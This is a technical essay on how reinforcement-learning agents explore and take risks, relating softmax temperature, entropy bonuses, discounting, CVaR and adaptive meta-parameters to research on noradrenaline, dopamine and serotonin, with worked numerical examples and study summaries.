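Directed exploration adds a bonus to actions the agent knows little about. A simple version scores each action as

Q + c/√n

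where n is the number of times the agent has tried it and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c = 1, action A has an average of 1.0 after 100 tries, and action B has an average of 0.8 after 4. The scores are 1.1 and 1.3, so the agent tries B. If B's average stays at 0.8, the agent returns to A after eight more tries, when B's score has dropped below 1.1. A softmax agent with β = 1 and the same estimates would pick B 45% of the time for as long as the estimates lasted.

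A simpler variant, the novelty bonus, applies only to actions the agent has never tried, so it needs no record of uncertainty. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible value for each action from the agent's beliefs and chooses the action with the highest draw. Its choices become less random as the agent becomes more certain.

The designer still has to set the size of the bonus, in the same units as the reward, and choose what the agent receives it for. If an agent gets a bonus for every surprising outcome, it will keep returning to a source of pure noise indefinitely, because the noise never becomes predictable. A bonus based on visit counts shrinks even for a noise source, but in a large environment an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so the designer has to decide which states count as the same.

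### Why noradrenaline could raise or lower β

In Doya's proposal, more noradrenaline means a higher β and less random choice. Most later theories say the reverse, although they start from much the same formula. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, describe noradrenaline as raising the gain of the neurons it reaches:

activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain × net input))

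If the net input is the difference between two action values, this is the softmax rule for two actions, with gain in place of β. Higher gain should then make choices more consistent, as Doya proposed, but timing complicates this prediction.

The evidence came from monkeys that had to release a lever when they saw one visual target and ignore a similar one. When the monkeys were doing well, neurons in the locus coeruleus fired a burst about 100 milliseconds after the target and about 200 milliseconds before the lever release, and barely responded to the other image. At other times, background firing was high, the bursts were weak or absent, and the monkeys made more false alarms and looked away more. Preliminary drug infusions into the locus coeruleus suggested that the firing helped cause the change in performance. Lowering the background rate in one unusually distractible monkey improved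 its performance, while raising it in others made them perform worse.

A computer model by Marius Usher and colleagues (1999) reproduced both patterns. A simple numerical example shows why the timing of the gain matters. Suppose a neuron triggers a response when gain × input exceeds 2. The target provides an input of 1.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is always present.

| Gain | Response to the target | False alarm at any one moment |
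|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 2, but only when the target appears | 84% | 0.003% |
| Always 2 | 84% | 2.3% |

A brief rise in gain at the right moment amplifies mostly signal, but a constant rise also amplifies unrelated activity. With the constant rise, the chance of a false alarm reaches 21% over ten moments without a target. High gain within one decision can therefore mean low β across the animal's behaviour as a whole, which is why theories based on bursts and theories based on the background level predict opposite signs for the effect on β.

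In Aston-Jones and Cohen's adaptive gain theory, the distractible state helps an animal explore. While a task is rewarding, bursts of firing help the animal exploit it. When the reward declines for long enough, background noradrenaline rises, and the animal becomes more likely to try something else. When experimenters swapped the monkeys' target and non-target, background firing rose until the monkeys had learned the new rule. In people, pupil width, an indirect sign of locus coeruleus activity, peaked when they gave up on a series of increasingly difficult problems.

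In 2005, Sebastien Bouret and Susan Sara proposed a different theory, network reset, in which a burst of noradrenaline interrupts the pattern of activity that supports the current behaviour and lets a new one form. The burst should accompany any switch, including one back to a familiar and rewarding task. *Explore or reset* tested this by letting people move freely between mental work and leisure. Their pupils widened briefly when they switched in either direction, which favours a reset over a signal specific to exploring. An agent's equivalent would be to discard its current estimates or strategy, as when unexpected uncertainty restarts learning, and changing β would not do that.

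### Testing noradrenaline in animals and people

Gowan Tervo and colleagues (2014) had rats play against computer opponents that tried to predict their choices. The rats exploited patterns in weak opponents' play and became unpredictable against strong ones. According to the summary in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017), increasing noradrenaline release in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area that helps to evaluate costs, made it easier for the rats to choose randomly, and suppressing the release made it harder. This is good causal evidence for adaptive gain, but only for one brain area. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024) moved the food in a maze and found that rats with less noradrenaline in the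 same area kept returning to empty arms, but suppressing noradrenaline throughout the brain made rats return to them less.

*Dual contributions of noradrenaline to behavioural flexibility and motivation* also points towards adaptive gain. Clonidine, which reduces locus coeruleus activity, made three monkeys' choices more consistent, especially at higher doses. It did not change how often they switched between options or how willing they were to work, so it seems to have reduced noise without making them more reluctant to switch.

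Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, separated several kinds of exploration in one task. Sixty people took a placebo, 40 mg of propranolol (which blocks certain noradrenaline receptors) or 400 mg of amisulpride (which blocks certain dopamine receptors). They then chose among three trees that gave apples of different sizes, after seeing up to three sample apples from each. They had one pick in some rounds and six in others. One kind of tree had a visibly poor sample. An agent using softmax or an information bonus should hardly ever choose it, so picks of that tree mostly measure ε, the chance of ignoring value altogether.

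People on propranolol chose the poor tree less often than people on placebo (p = 0.005) and were more likely to repeat their choice when the same round came up again (p = 0.001). Their fitted ε was lower by 0.71 standard deviations. If ε follows a bell curve in each group, a random person on propranolol would have a lower ε than a random person on placebo about 69% of the time. Neither drug had a detectable effect on how often people chose a tree they had no samples from.

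Dubois and colleagues argue that those random picks were not lapses of attention. People chose the poor tree more often when they had six picks, and so could use what they learned, but that difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Their stronger argument is that the random picks were no faster or slower than other choices.

Raising noradrenaline should have had the opposite effect, but in people it did not. Warren and colleagues gave 22 volunteers atomoxetine, which increases noradrenaline outside cells, in one session and a placebo in another. The volunteers first made four forced choices between two gambling options, which controlled what they knew about each, and then made 1, 6 or 11 free choices. They picked the option with the lower average 33% of the time when they had one free choice and 39% of the time on the first of six, so they explored more when they could use the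 information in later choices.

Warren and colleagues fitted a measure of decision noise, in which a higher number means more random choice. When people knew more about one option than the other, their decision noise on placebo rose from 5.2 in games with one free choice to 9.8 in games with six. On atomoxetine it rose only from 6.2 to 7.6. When people knew equally much about both options, the drug limited the increase only in the longest games. Atomoxetine did not affect the information bonus, so it changed random but not directed exploration. The researchers had predicted this, but they expected random exploration to change in the opposite direction.

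Possible explanations are that the drug strengthened bursts more than the background level, that it affected other neuromodulators, or that noradrenaline's effect reverses between low and high levels. Some evidence from mice supports the last explanation. In *Adrenergic Modulation of Cortical Gain and Sensory Processing*, drugs that lowered noradrenaline and drugs that raised it both impaired visual discrimination. But an effect that can reverse could fit almost any result unless researchers first measure whether an animal's noradrenaline starts low or high, and these drug studies did not.

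The experiments that lowered noradrenaline across the brain gave more consistent results, and they mostly found that choices became less random, the opposite of what Doya's theory predicts. The propranolol result also concerns ε, not β. This matters to anyone implementing the theory, because changing β mainly affects choices between options of similar value, while changing ε affects how often the agent chooses options it has good reason to think are bad.

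### What dopamine adds

Dopamine may affect exploration too. Beeler describes an experiment in which mice with raised tonic dopamine worked for food at two levers whose relative value kept changing. Fitting a learning model to their choices showed that past rewards influenced them less than they influenced the choices of ordinary mice, which corresponds to a lower β. Beeler proposes that tonic dopamine regulates thrift, so that an animal with plenty of energy is freer to act against what it has learned and explore.

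The fitted β depends on the scale of rewards, a problem that designers also face. Behaviour reveals only the product of β and how much the animal values rewards, so a mouse that values each pellet half as much looks exactly like a mouse with half the β. The human meta-analysis of dopamine drugs suggested that dopamine makes rewards seem larger, which would raise the fitted β. The fitted β was lower in these mice, so that explanation does not account for the result.

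The evidence in people is more limited. Amisulpride did not change random or novelty-driven choices in Dubois and colleagues' study. *Learning Efficiently in Uncertain and Structured Worlds* (D'Ambrogio, 2026) used high-resolution brain scans while people decided whether to gather more information or make their choice. The ventral tegmental area, one of the main sources of dopamine, carried opposing signals for the value of information and the value of choosing. This is consistent with a role in directed exploration, but scans cannot distinguish dopamine neurons from neighbouring cells or show that the signals caused the decision.

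### Paying an agent to stay random

Many modern agents learn a policy directly instead of applying softmax to a table of values. As they improve, they put more and more probability on a few actions, and exploration fades whether or not they have found the best ones. The usual countermeasure is to reward randomness itself, measured by policy entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

For two actions, H is 0.69 when the agent picks each half the time, 0.58 for a 73% preference and 0.04 for a 99.3% preference. The agent maximises reward + τH, where the weight τ is the temperature. (Many papers write τ as α, but it is not the learning rate.) For a single choice, the policy that maximises this sum is the softmax with β = 1/τ, so a fixed τ has the same problem as a fixed β, which is that its effect depends on the size of the rewards. A τ of 0.01, a common default, is large if rewards are around 0.01 and negligible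 if they are around 100.

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues solved this in 2018 for soft actor-critic, an algorithm they developed for robots and other continuous control problems. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the agent adjusts the temperature to meet it:

τ ← τ − η(H − H_target)

where η is a small step size. If the policy is less random than the target, τ rises and randomness pays more. In the two-action example, a target of 0.58 leads to τ = 1. If every reward grows tenfold, τ climbs to 10, and the agent still picks the better action 73% of the time.

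For continuous actions, whose entropy can be negative, the usual target is an entropy of −1 for each dimension of the action, such as each joint of a robot arm. If a joint's command ranges from −1 to 1, a command with this entropy is as random as one chosen uniformly from a band covering about 18% of the range.

The target is easier to choose than τ because it does not depend on the reward scale, but a fixed target requires an agent that has found the right answer to stay as random as one that has not. Averaging the target over states reduces this problem, since the agent can be precise where mistakes lose a lot of reward and random where they lose little. A fixed target also does not rise when rewards become scarce, which is the main change adaptive gain theory recommends. Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002) had already built an agent that adjusted its randomness when it detected a change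 in a maze, though such methods add settings that must also be chosen.

A second drawback depends on γ. Soft actor-critic counts future entropy as well as present entropy, so choosing uniformly at random between two actions forever adds 0.69τ/(1−γ) to the agent's objective. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.2, that is about 14. If finishing the task earns 10 and ends the episode, the agent scores higher by acting randomly forever than by finishing. A designer who sees an agent avoid finishing can check this calculation before changing the reward.

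### How language models stop exploring

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce a language model's entropy quickly. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 30% of the time, and fails the other 10%. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average score is 0.9, so each correct answer beats the average by 0.1. A softmax policy's average update to each option is proportional to the option's current probability times that margin, which is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B. On average, each update therefore favors A over B, although B is just as good, and the model gradually loses a method that might be needed for a harder problem.

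Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured this in 2025 across 11 models. In runs without any entropy control, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first twelfth of training. Performance R followed entropy H closely along the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b

with a and b fitted for each model and task. When entropy reaches zero, performance stops at b − a, so a developer can estimate the ceiling from the early part of a run. The curve describes runs under one training method, however, and a method that preserves useful variety can end up above it.

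Low entropy also reduces the information available for training. GRPO compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. With 16 attempts per group, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 15% of groups. If its success rate drops to 0.1%, it gets one in only 1.6% of groups.

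An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but its weight is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that small weights barely slowed the collapse and a large one made entropy explode. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense at any given point, and a plain bonus rewards it for spreading probability over those too. Training for Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model released in 2025, instead used a target and applied the bonus only when average entropy dropped below 0.2 per token, which is about as random as a 95–5 split between two tokens.

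Other remedies change which updates the model makes. Training methods commonly stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in one round of updates. In one round, a token at 90% can therefore reach 100%, but a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%. DAPO, a method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University (2025), raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower limit unchanged. A token then needs at least 16 rounds to grow from 1% to 50%, instead of 22. In DAPO's tests, this change raised the score on a mathematics competition from 36% to 38%, a small part of the method's total gain.

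Cui and colleagues instead limited training's effect on the few tokens that were reducing entropy the most, which were already likely and becoming more so. This raised average scores on mathematics tests by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked as well as training on all of them in an 8-billion-parameter model, and better in larger ones. These tokens tend to occur where the reasoning could go in different directions. Average entropy is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor target on its own, because a model can raise it by varying words that don't matter.

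### Information pays off later

Exploration gives up reward now for a chance of more later, so γ limits how much of it is worthwhile. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1 per step, and an untried one has a 5% chance of giving 2 per step forever and otherwise gives nothing. Trying the new action once gives up 0.9 of immediate reward on average, and the chance of earning an extra 1 at every later step is worth 0.05γ/(1−γ). Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.947, and an agent with γ = 0.9 does best by never trying it.

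Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, compared two agents that could give up reward for information before committing to an answer. One planned for reward alone, while the other added a bonus equal to the expected reduction in its uncertainty. In one task, the agents had to identify which of four conditions was present, using two tests that were each 80% accurate. In the other, they had to find the best of four options, which they could first inspect with the same accuracy. Each figure below comes from 500 episodes.

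| γ | Diagnosis, reward only | Diagnosis, with bonus | Best option, reward only | Best option, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 88.0% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.95 | 88.2% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 90.2% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| 1.00 | 89.6% | 97.4% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

At γ = 0.9 the agent did slightly worse with the bonus, but the differences are within the range of chance. At γ = 0.99 the bonus raised success by 7 points in the first task and 22 in the second. The agent with the bonus also ran more tests at the higher γ, about ten instead of six in the diagnosis task. Performance was robust to γ only in a third task with a single kind of observation, though Cooper and Velasquez call it robust elsewhere in the paper.

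The reward lost by waiting explains the change better than their account, which is that a low γ cuts the horizon below the number of tests the agent needs. The horizon at γ = 0.9 is 10 steps, and the agent in the second task makes only about five inspections. If the agent is 60% sure which option is best, and the best option gives a reward of 10 while the others give 1, choosing now has an expected reward of 6.4. Waiting one step reduces that by 0.64 at γ = 0.9, 0.32 at γ = 0.95 and 0.06 at γ = 0.99. The bonus for a test that is 80% accurate is at most 0.19, so it can outweigh the loss only at γ = 0.99.

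The same arithmetic undercuts the paper's main claim, that theory fixes the weight of the bonus at 1 and leaves nothing to tune. If every reward grew tenfold, a bonus of at most 0.19 would hardly matter. A weight of 1 did well with the rewards the researchers chose. In the search for the best option, it earned 6.27 per episode, compared with 5.65 for no bonus and 3.78 for a weight of 100, which found the best option almost every time but lost too much reward to inspections. However, a weight of 1 was close to the best for reward in at most 32% of 100 randomly generated two-state problems.

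All this applies to information that the agent can use within the same episode. The randomness from an entropy bonus mostly gives the training process varied examples, and its benefits come in later episodes, which no setting of γ takes into account. A language model trained on single answers with γ = 1 has no incentive to ask a clarifying question, however high its entropy, because the episode ends before the user replies. To encourage such questions, developers have to extend the episode to include the user's reply and the model's next answer.

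## Controlling how much risk an agent takes

An agent is risk-seeking if it prefers an uncertain reward to a sure reward that is at least as large as the uncertain one's average. For example, an even chance of 10 or nothing averages 5. An agent that prefers this gamble to a sure 6 is risk-seeking, and an agent that prefers a sure 4 to the gamble is risk-averse. The basic agent compares averages, so it is neither.

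Choosing the gamble once is weak evidence that an agent seeks risk. The agent may be exploring to learn the gamble's reward, or it may have a low β and have chosen the gamble by chance. These cases need different fixes, so a designer should identify the cause before changing the agent.

### Testing for a taste for risk

A good test varies how well the agent knows the options and includes a comparison without a gamble. The table shows how often three softmax agents would take the worse option over a sure 6. The noisy agent has accurate values and β = 0.5. The other two agents have β = 2. The explorer adds a bonus of 2 to any new option, and the risk-taker values the gamble at 7.5.

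| Agent | Gamble, when new | Gamble, when familiar | Sure 5, when familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Exploring | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Risk-taking | 95% | 95% | 12% |

The noisy agent chooses a sure 5 and a gamble that averages 5 equally often. The explorer stops favoring the gamble once it has learned the payoffs, and it should also ignore its exploration bonus when no later choice could benefit from the information. Only the risk-taker keeps choosing the gamble over the sure 5.

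The designer of an artificial agent can also inspect its internal estimates. Lee and colleagues train several copies of their agent and estimate how much outcomes vary and how much the copies disagree about the average outcome. If the copies agree and the agent still favours the option with variable outcomes, curiosity is an unlikely explanation.

### How unequal learning rates create an attitude to risk

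Suppose an agent uses a learning rate of α⁺ when an outcome is better than expected and α⁻ when it is worse. Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, explain that such an agent learns a biased value for any uncertain reward. With an even gamble on 10 or 0, a win raises the estimate V by α⁺(10 − V) and a loss lowers it by α⁻V. The two balance when

V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

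With rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, V settles at 7.5, where a win adds 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and a loss subtracts 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75. The agent learns the value of a sure 6 correctly, because the error for a sure reward shrinks to zero at either rate. It therefore prefers the gamble to the sure 6, although the gamble averages only 5. If the rates are reversed, V settles at 2.5 and the agent prefers a sure 3 to the gamble.

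The bias is larger when the reward is large but unlikely. A 10% chance of 50 also averages 5, but the optimistic agent values it at 12.5 and the pessimistic one at 1.8.

The ratio of the rates determines the average estimate, and their size determines how much the estimate fluctuates. Dividing both rates by ten leaves the average at 7.5 but reduces the standard deviation from about 1.3 to 0.4. With the larger rates, three losses in a row take the estimate from 7.5 to 5.5. An agent that always takes the option it values most will then switch to the sure 6 and never try the risky option again, so it never corrects the low estimate that bad luck produced. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001. The effect can make an agent look cautious even when α⁺ and α⁻ are equal, so a test should make the agent sample both options regularly.

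Romero Pinto and Uchida suggest that tonic dopamine shifts the ratio in the brain. Some cells in the striatum have D1 receptors and learn mainly from bursts of dopamine, while others have D2 receptors and learn mainly from dips. In the model, a cell learns more when a small change in dopamine causes a larger change in the share of its receptors that are occupied. The simplest formula for that share is c/(c + K), where c is the dopamine concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors. The model uses a K of 1,000 nanomolar for D1 and 10 nanomolar for D2.

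With these numbers, and if the cells are otherwise alike, learning from good and bad surprises is balanced at a tonic dopamine level of 100 nanomolar. At 200, most D2 receptors stay occupied during a dip, and α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) rises to 0.75. At 50, the ratio falls to 0.25. Doubling tonic dopamine from 100 nanomolar would raise the value of the even gamble from 5 to 7.5, and halving it would lower the value to 2.5. The size of this effect depends on the hundredfold difference between the receptors, which some researchers have questioned.

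### Dopamine neurons with different expectations

Several predictors with different ratios can represent risk without being biased as a group. If α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in three predictors, their estimates for the even gamble are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, but all three estimates for a sure 5 are 5. The average estimate is 5 for both options, and the spread shows which one is uncertain. Learning a range of possible returns instead of one average is called distributional reinforcement learning. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos made it practical for deep networks in 2017, and the Atari agent Rainbow used it soon afterwards.

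In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for the same arrangement in mice. The mice received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. If the neurons all shared one prediction, they should have responded in the same direction. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired significantly above baseline and 5 significantly below, so differences between mice cannot explain the result.

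The theory also predicts that neurons which respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should encode higher reward predictions. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation (P < 0.001). The slope for good surprises averaged 0.48 of the two slopes' sum, where 0.5 is neutral, so the population as a whole was close to neutral. In another task, a cue announced a 50% chance of reward. Ten of 31 neurons responded to it optimistically, more as they did to a 90% cue, and nine pessimistically, more as they did to a 10% cue. Chance would produce about three such neurons in total.

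The group could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' firing. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) explains that the reconstruction assumes from the start that the firing rates are the errors of a distributional learner, so it is weaker evidence than the correlation.

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, later reported the same link between optimism and asymmetry in 41 neurons from the anterior cingulate cortex of two monkeys. When the value of the cues kept changing, some neurons learned faster from good surprises and others from bad ones, which corresponds directly to unequal α⁺ and α⁻. The group found little evidence of this in other prefrontal areas, where fewer neurons signalled prediction errors.

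Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, trained mice on odours that predicted either a fixed 4 microlitres of water or an even chance of 2 or 6. Activity in the striatum distinguished the fixed reward from the variable one. Destroying dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice weakened this distinction but left the signal for average reward intact. Cells with D1 receptors mainly represented the upper end of the reward distribution, and cells with D2 receptors the lower end. But the mice licked equally in anticipation of both rewards, so they showed no visible preference for or against risk.

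### Acting on the worst outcomes

An artificial agent can also estimate risk without using it to choose actions. Most distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average return, and they benefit because predicting a whole distribution helps the network learn more useful features. To make such an agent cautious, the designer has to change how it scores the distribution.

A common score is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of outcomes, taken from the worst up. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a certain reward of 5 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. If the fraction is 10%, the certain reward scores 5 and the gamble scores 0.

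Using CVaR alone can make an agent far too cautious. If CVaR averages the worst 10% of outcomes, an 89% chance of 100 also scores 0, because all of those outcomes are failures. The agent would therefore choose a certain reward of 1 instead. A milder score averages CVaR with the mean. With equal weights, the 89% chance scores 44.5 and the even gamble scores 2.5.

In a task with many steps, the designer also has to decide whether to apply CVaR to the total return or at every step. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 10 with equal probability at each of 100 steps, without discounting, and CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. The total return averages 500, and the worst half of totals averages about 460. If the agent applies CVaR at every step, it values each step at 0, and so the total at 0, as if it would receive 0 every time.

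Nested CVaR, the step-by-step version, is easier to plan with because the agent can work backwards from the end, as it does with ordinary values. Trinh and colleagues used it in a planner that stores a distribution for each action instead of an average. In their tests, the planner had fewer catastrophic outcomes on tasks where the cautious plan differed from the one with the best average.

Applying CVaR to the total return, called static CVaR, is usually closer to what a designer wants, but it is harder to learn. The best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, because a loss that is tolerable after a lucky start could make the total very low after an unlucky one. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe two further problems. When CVaR is set to cover the worst 10% of returns, the standard method learns from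 only the worst 10 of every 100 episodes and discards successes the agent could learn from. And if those 10 episodes all have the same return, as when an untrained agent fails every time, the agent learns nothing.

Ido Greenberg and colleagues, who named the first problem "blindness to success" in 2022, start training on all the episodes and gradually narrow to the worst ones. Luo and Delage instead add a second learning signal that uses every episode. In tasks where they could check whether the agent was avoiding risk, their method consistently outperformed the alternatives they tested.

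A cautious agent can still explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines optimistic exploration with a limit on the average of the worst costs. Some exploration is necessary because an agent can't avoid a disaster that is missing from its estimates, whatever score it uses. An outcome with a 1% chance per episode is absent from 37% of 100-episode samples.

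### Dopamine drugs and gambling

Some evidence that dopamine affects risk-taking comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and some patients develop compulsions. *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, a 2014 review, reports pathological gambling in 1.7% to 6.1% of Parkinson's patients, compared with 0.9% to 2.5% of the general public.

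*Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports that the combined rate of such compulsions, which include compulsive shopping, sex and eating, ranged from 2.6% to 34.8% across studies of Parkinson's patients. The most useful comparison comes from the DOMINION study of 3,090 patients (Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 2010). At least one of four such compulsions affected 17.1% of patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of patients not taking them.

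Patients were not assigned to agonists at random, so part of this gap may reflect who receives them. Younger patients are more likely to take agonists, and early onset of the disease is a risk factor for gambling. *Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinically Defined Parkinson's Disease* mentions one study that found no correlation between agonists and compulsions. But some people who take agonists for restless legs develop the same compulsions, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole cause.

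Unequal learning rates offer one explanation. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2004 that Parkinson's patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication reversed this. An agonist keeps stimulating receptors during a dip in dopamine, so it may mask the dip that signals a lost bet. If this halved α⁻ in someone whose rates had been equal, the value of the even gamble would rise from 5 to 6.7.

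Dopamine may also act at the moment of choice. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* (Jaskir, Frank and Liljeholm, 2023) describes a model in which separate pathways emphasise the good and bad outcomes of each action, and the dopamine level determines which pathway has more influence. A drug that changes dopamine levels could therefore make a patient gamble without changing what the patient has learned.

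Neither explanation is specific to risk, and compulsive eating and shopping involve fairly certain rewards. The drugs may therefore make rewards in general harder to resist. Mkrtchian and colleagues found that dopamine drugs increased risk-taking in healthy volunteers, but the effect appeared only when they excluded outlying studies. The clinical evidence shows a serious side effect of agonists, but it doesn't establish that dopamine controls attitude to risk.

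### Serotonin and punishment

Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed in 2002 that serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent, signaling punishment while dopamine signals reward. Avery and Krichmar review evidence linking serotonin to predicting punishment and avoiding harm. If serotonin strengthens learning from bad outcomes, more of it should make people more cautious.

The drug evidence is mixed. Mkrtchian and colleagues found no clear effect of serotonin on attitude to risk. They estimated its overall effect on responses to punishment at 0.22 standard deviations, but this was uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.49). The effect became significant when they removed outliers. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* found that l-DOPA, which raises dopamine, and citalopram, which raises serotonin, had different but not opposite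 effects.

In a few studies in the meta-analysis, serotonin increased the learning rate for punishments (α⁻) but reduced how much each punishment counted, which suggests how it could affect learning without changing risk-taking. An agent with equal learning rates values an even gamble on winning or losing 10 at 0. Doubling α⁻ lowers that value to −3.3, but if the loss also counts as only −5, the value returns to 0. This explanation is speculative, and it gives a designer no reason to model caution on serotonin.

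### What to change when an agent gambles too much

If the agent passes the test for risk-taking, the designer should compare its value for the gamble with the gamble's actual average return. A value that is too high points to a fault in learning. Possible causes include unequal learning rates and limits on the size of rewards. Many Atari agents, for example, clip every reward to between −1 and 1. An action that usually earns 1 but has a 1% chance of losing 100 averages −0.01, but after clipping it appears to average 0.98.

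Noise can also inflate value estimates. Q-learning values a state at the highest estimate among its actions. If ten actions are all worth 5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 6.5. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it.

If the value is accurate, the agent is correctly pursuing its objective, and the objective has to change. When the reward understates the harm of a bad outcome, the designer should correct the reward. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument about language models in 2025. If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing has the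 higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

When the rewards are right but the designer still wants to avoid bad outcomes, a mixture of the mean return and CVaR (the average return over the worst outcomes) is a sensible choice. Setting the learning rate for positive prediction errors (α⁺) below the rate for negative ones (α⁻) is simpler, but it makes the agent slow to learn when outcomes improve.

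Changing γ is at best an indirect remedy. If the gamble and the sure reward arrive at the same time, γ discounts both by the same proportion, so the preference stays the same. If the losses come later than the gains, lowering γ encourages gambling. Suppose an action earns 3 now but has a 10% chance of losing 50 after 20 steps. An agent accepts it only if γ is below about 0.975. Raising γ does not correct a biased value either. If the even gamble repeats at every step and the learning rates are 0.3 and 0.1, the agent overvalues it by 25 at γ = 0.9 and by 250 at γ = 0.99.

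Adjusting β only changes how consistently the agent acts on its values. An agent that values the gamble at 7.5 and the sure payoff at 6 picks the gamble 82% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this to 54%, but it also makes all the agent's other choices more random. No positive β makes the agent choose the sure payoff more often than the gamble.

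## Letting the settings adjust themselves

The rules for setting γ, α and exploration all require the designer to know something beforehand, such as the distance to the reward, the noise in the outcomes or the size of the rewards. A meta-controller adjusts an agent's meta-parameters while it learns, so that the agent can measure some of this itself. Most evaluate a setting by a score called the outer objective, which is separate from the objective the agent is learning to maximise.

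Researchers have built four main kinds of meta-controller. The first calculates each setting with a formula based on a theory of the brain. The second makes small random changes to the settings and keeps those that raise reward. The third chooses among ready-made policies with different settings. The fourth, and most ambitious, learns part or all of the learning rule.

### A formula taken from the brain

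Lee and colleagues build a rule by answering their four design questions for one neuromodulator at a time. They assume that noradrenaline controls how randomly an animal chooses and that it signals unexpected uncertainty, which an artificial agent can estimate from the disagreement between several copies of itself. For acetylcholine, they assume that it controls the learning rate and signals how much of the total uncertainty comes from the agent's own ignorance. The two formulas are

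α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average E over the actions)

Here E, the model uncertainty, is the variance of the copies' estimates for an action, and A is the variance of the action's outcomes, which the agent estimates with a running average of δ². The first formula has the same form as the Kalman gain.

Suppose an agent has learned the values of two actions well, with E = 0.1 and A = 0.9 for both. Then α is 0.1 and β is 10, and if the values differ by 1, the agent picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time. When the payoffs change, the copies revise their estimates by different amounts, and E rises to 2.1. If A stays the same, α rises to 0.7 and β falls to 0.48, so the agent learns faster and picks the action it rates higher only 62% of the time. Both settings return toward their earlier values as the copies' estimates converge again.

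In practice A also rises after a change, which limits the increase in α. If the reward for an action suddenly drops from 4 to −2, the error is −6 and its square is 36. With a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new squared error, A rises from 0.9 to 4.4 and α reaches only 0.32.

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a five-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms that pay random amounts. The arms' average payoffs were between −5 and 5, and after every 500 steps there was a 40% chance that they changed. They compared the agent with a softmax agent whose α and β were fixed, and with Discounted-UCB, which adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, counting older tries for less. Over 210 random seeds, the adaptive agent lost more reward than the other two just after a change, but it did better by the time of the next change and lost less overall.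 Its advantage grew with the number of changes. Versions that received the true uncertainties did better still, so part of the remaining loss came from poor estimates of E and A.

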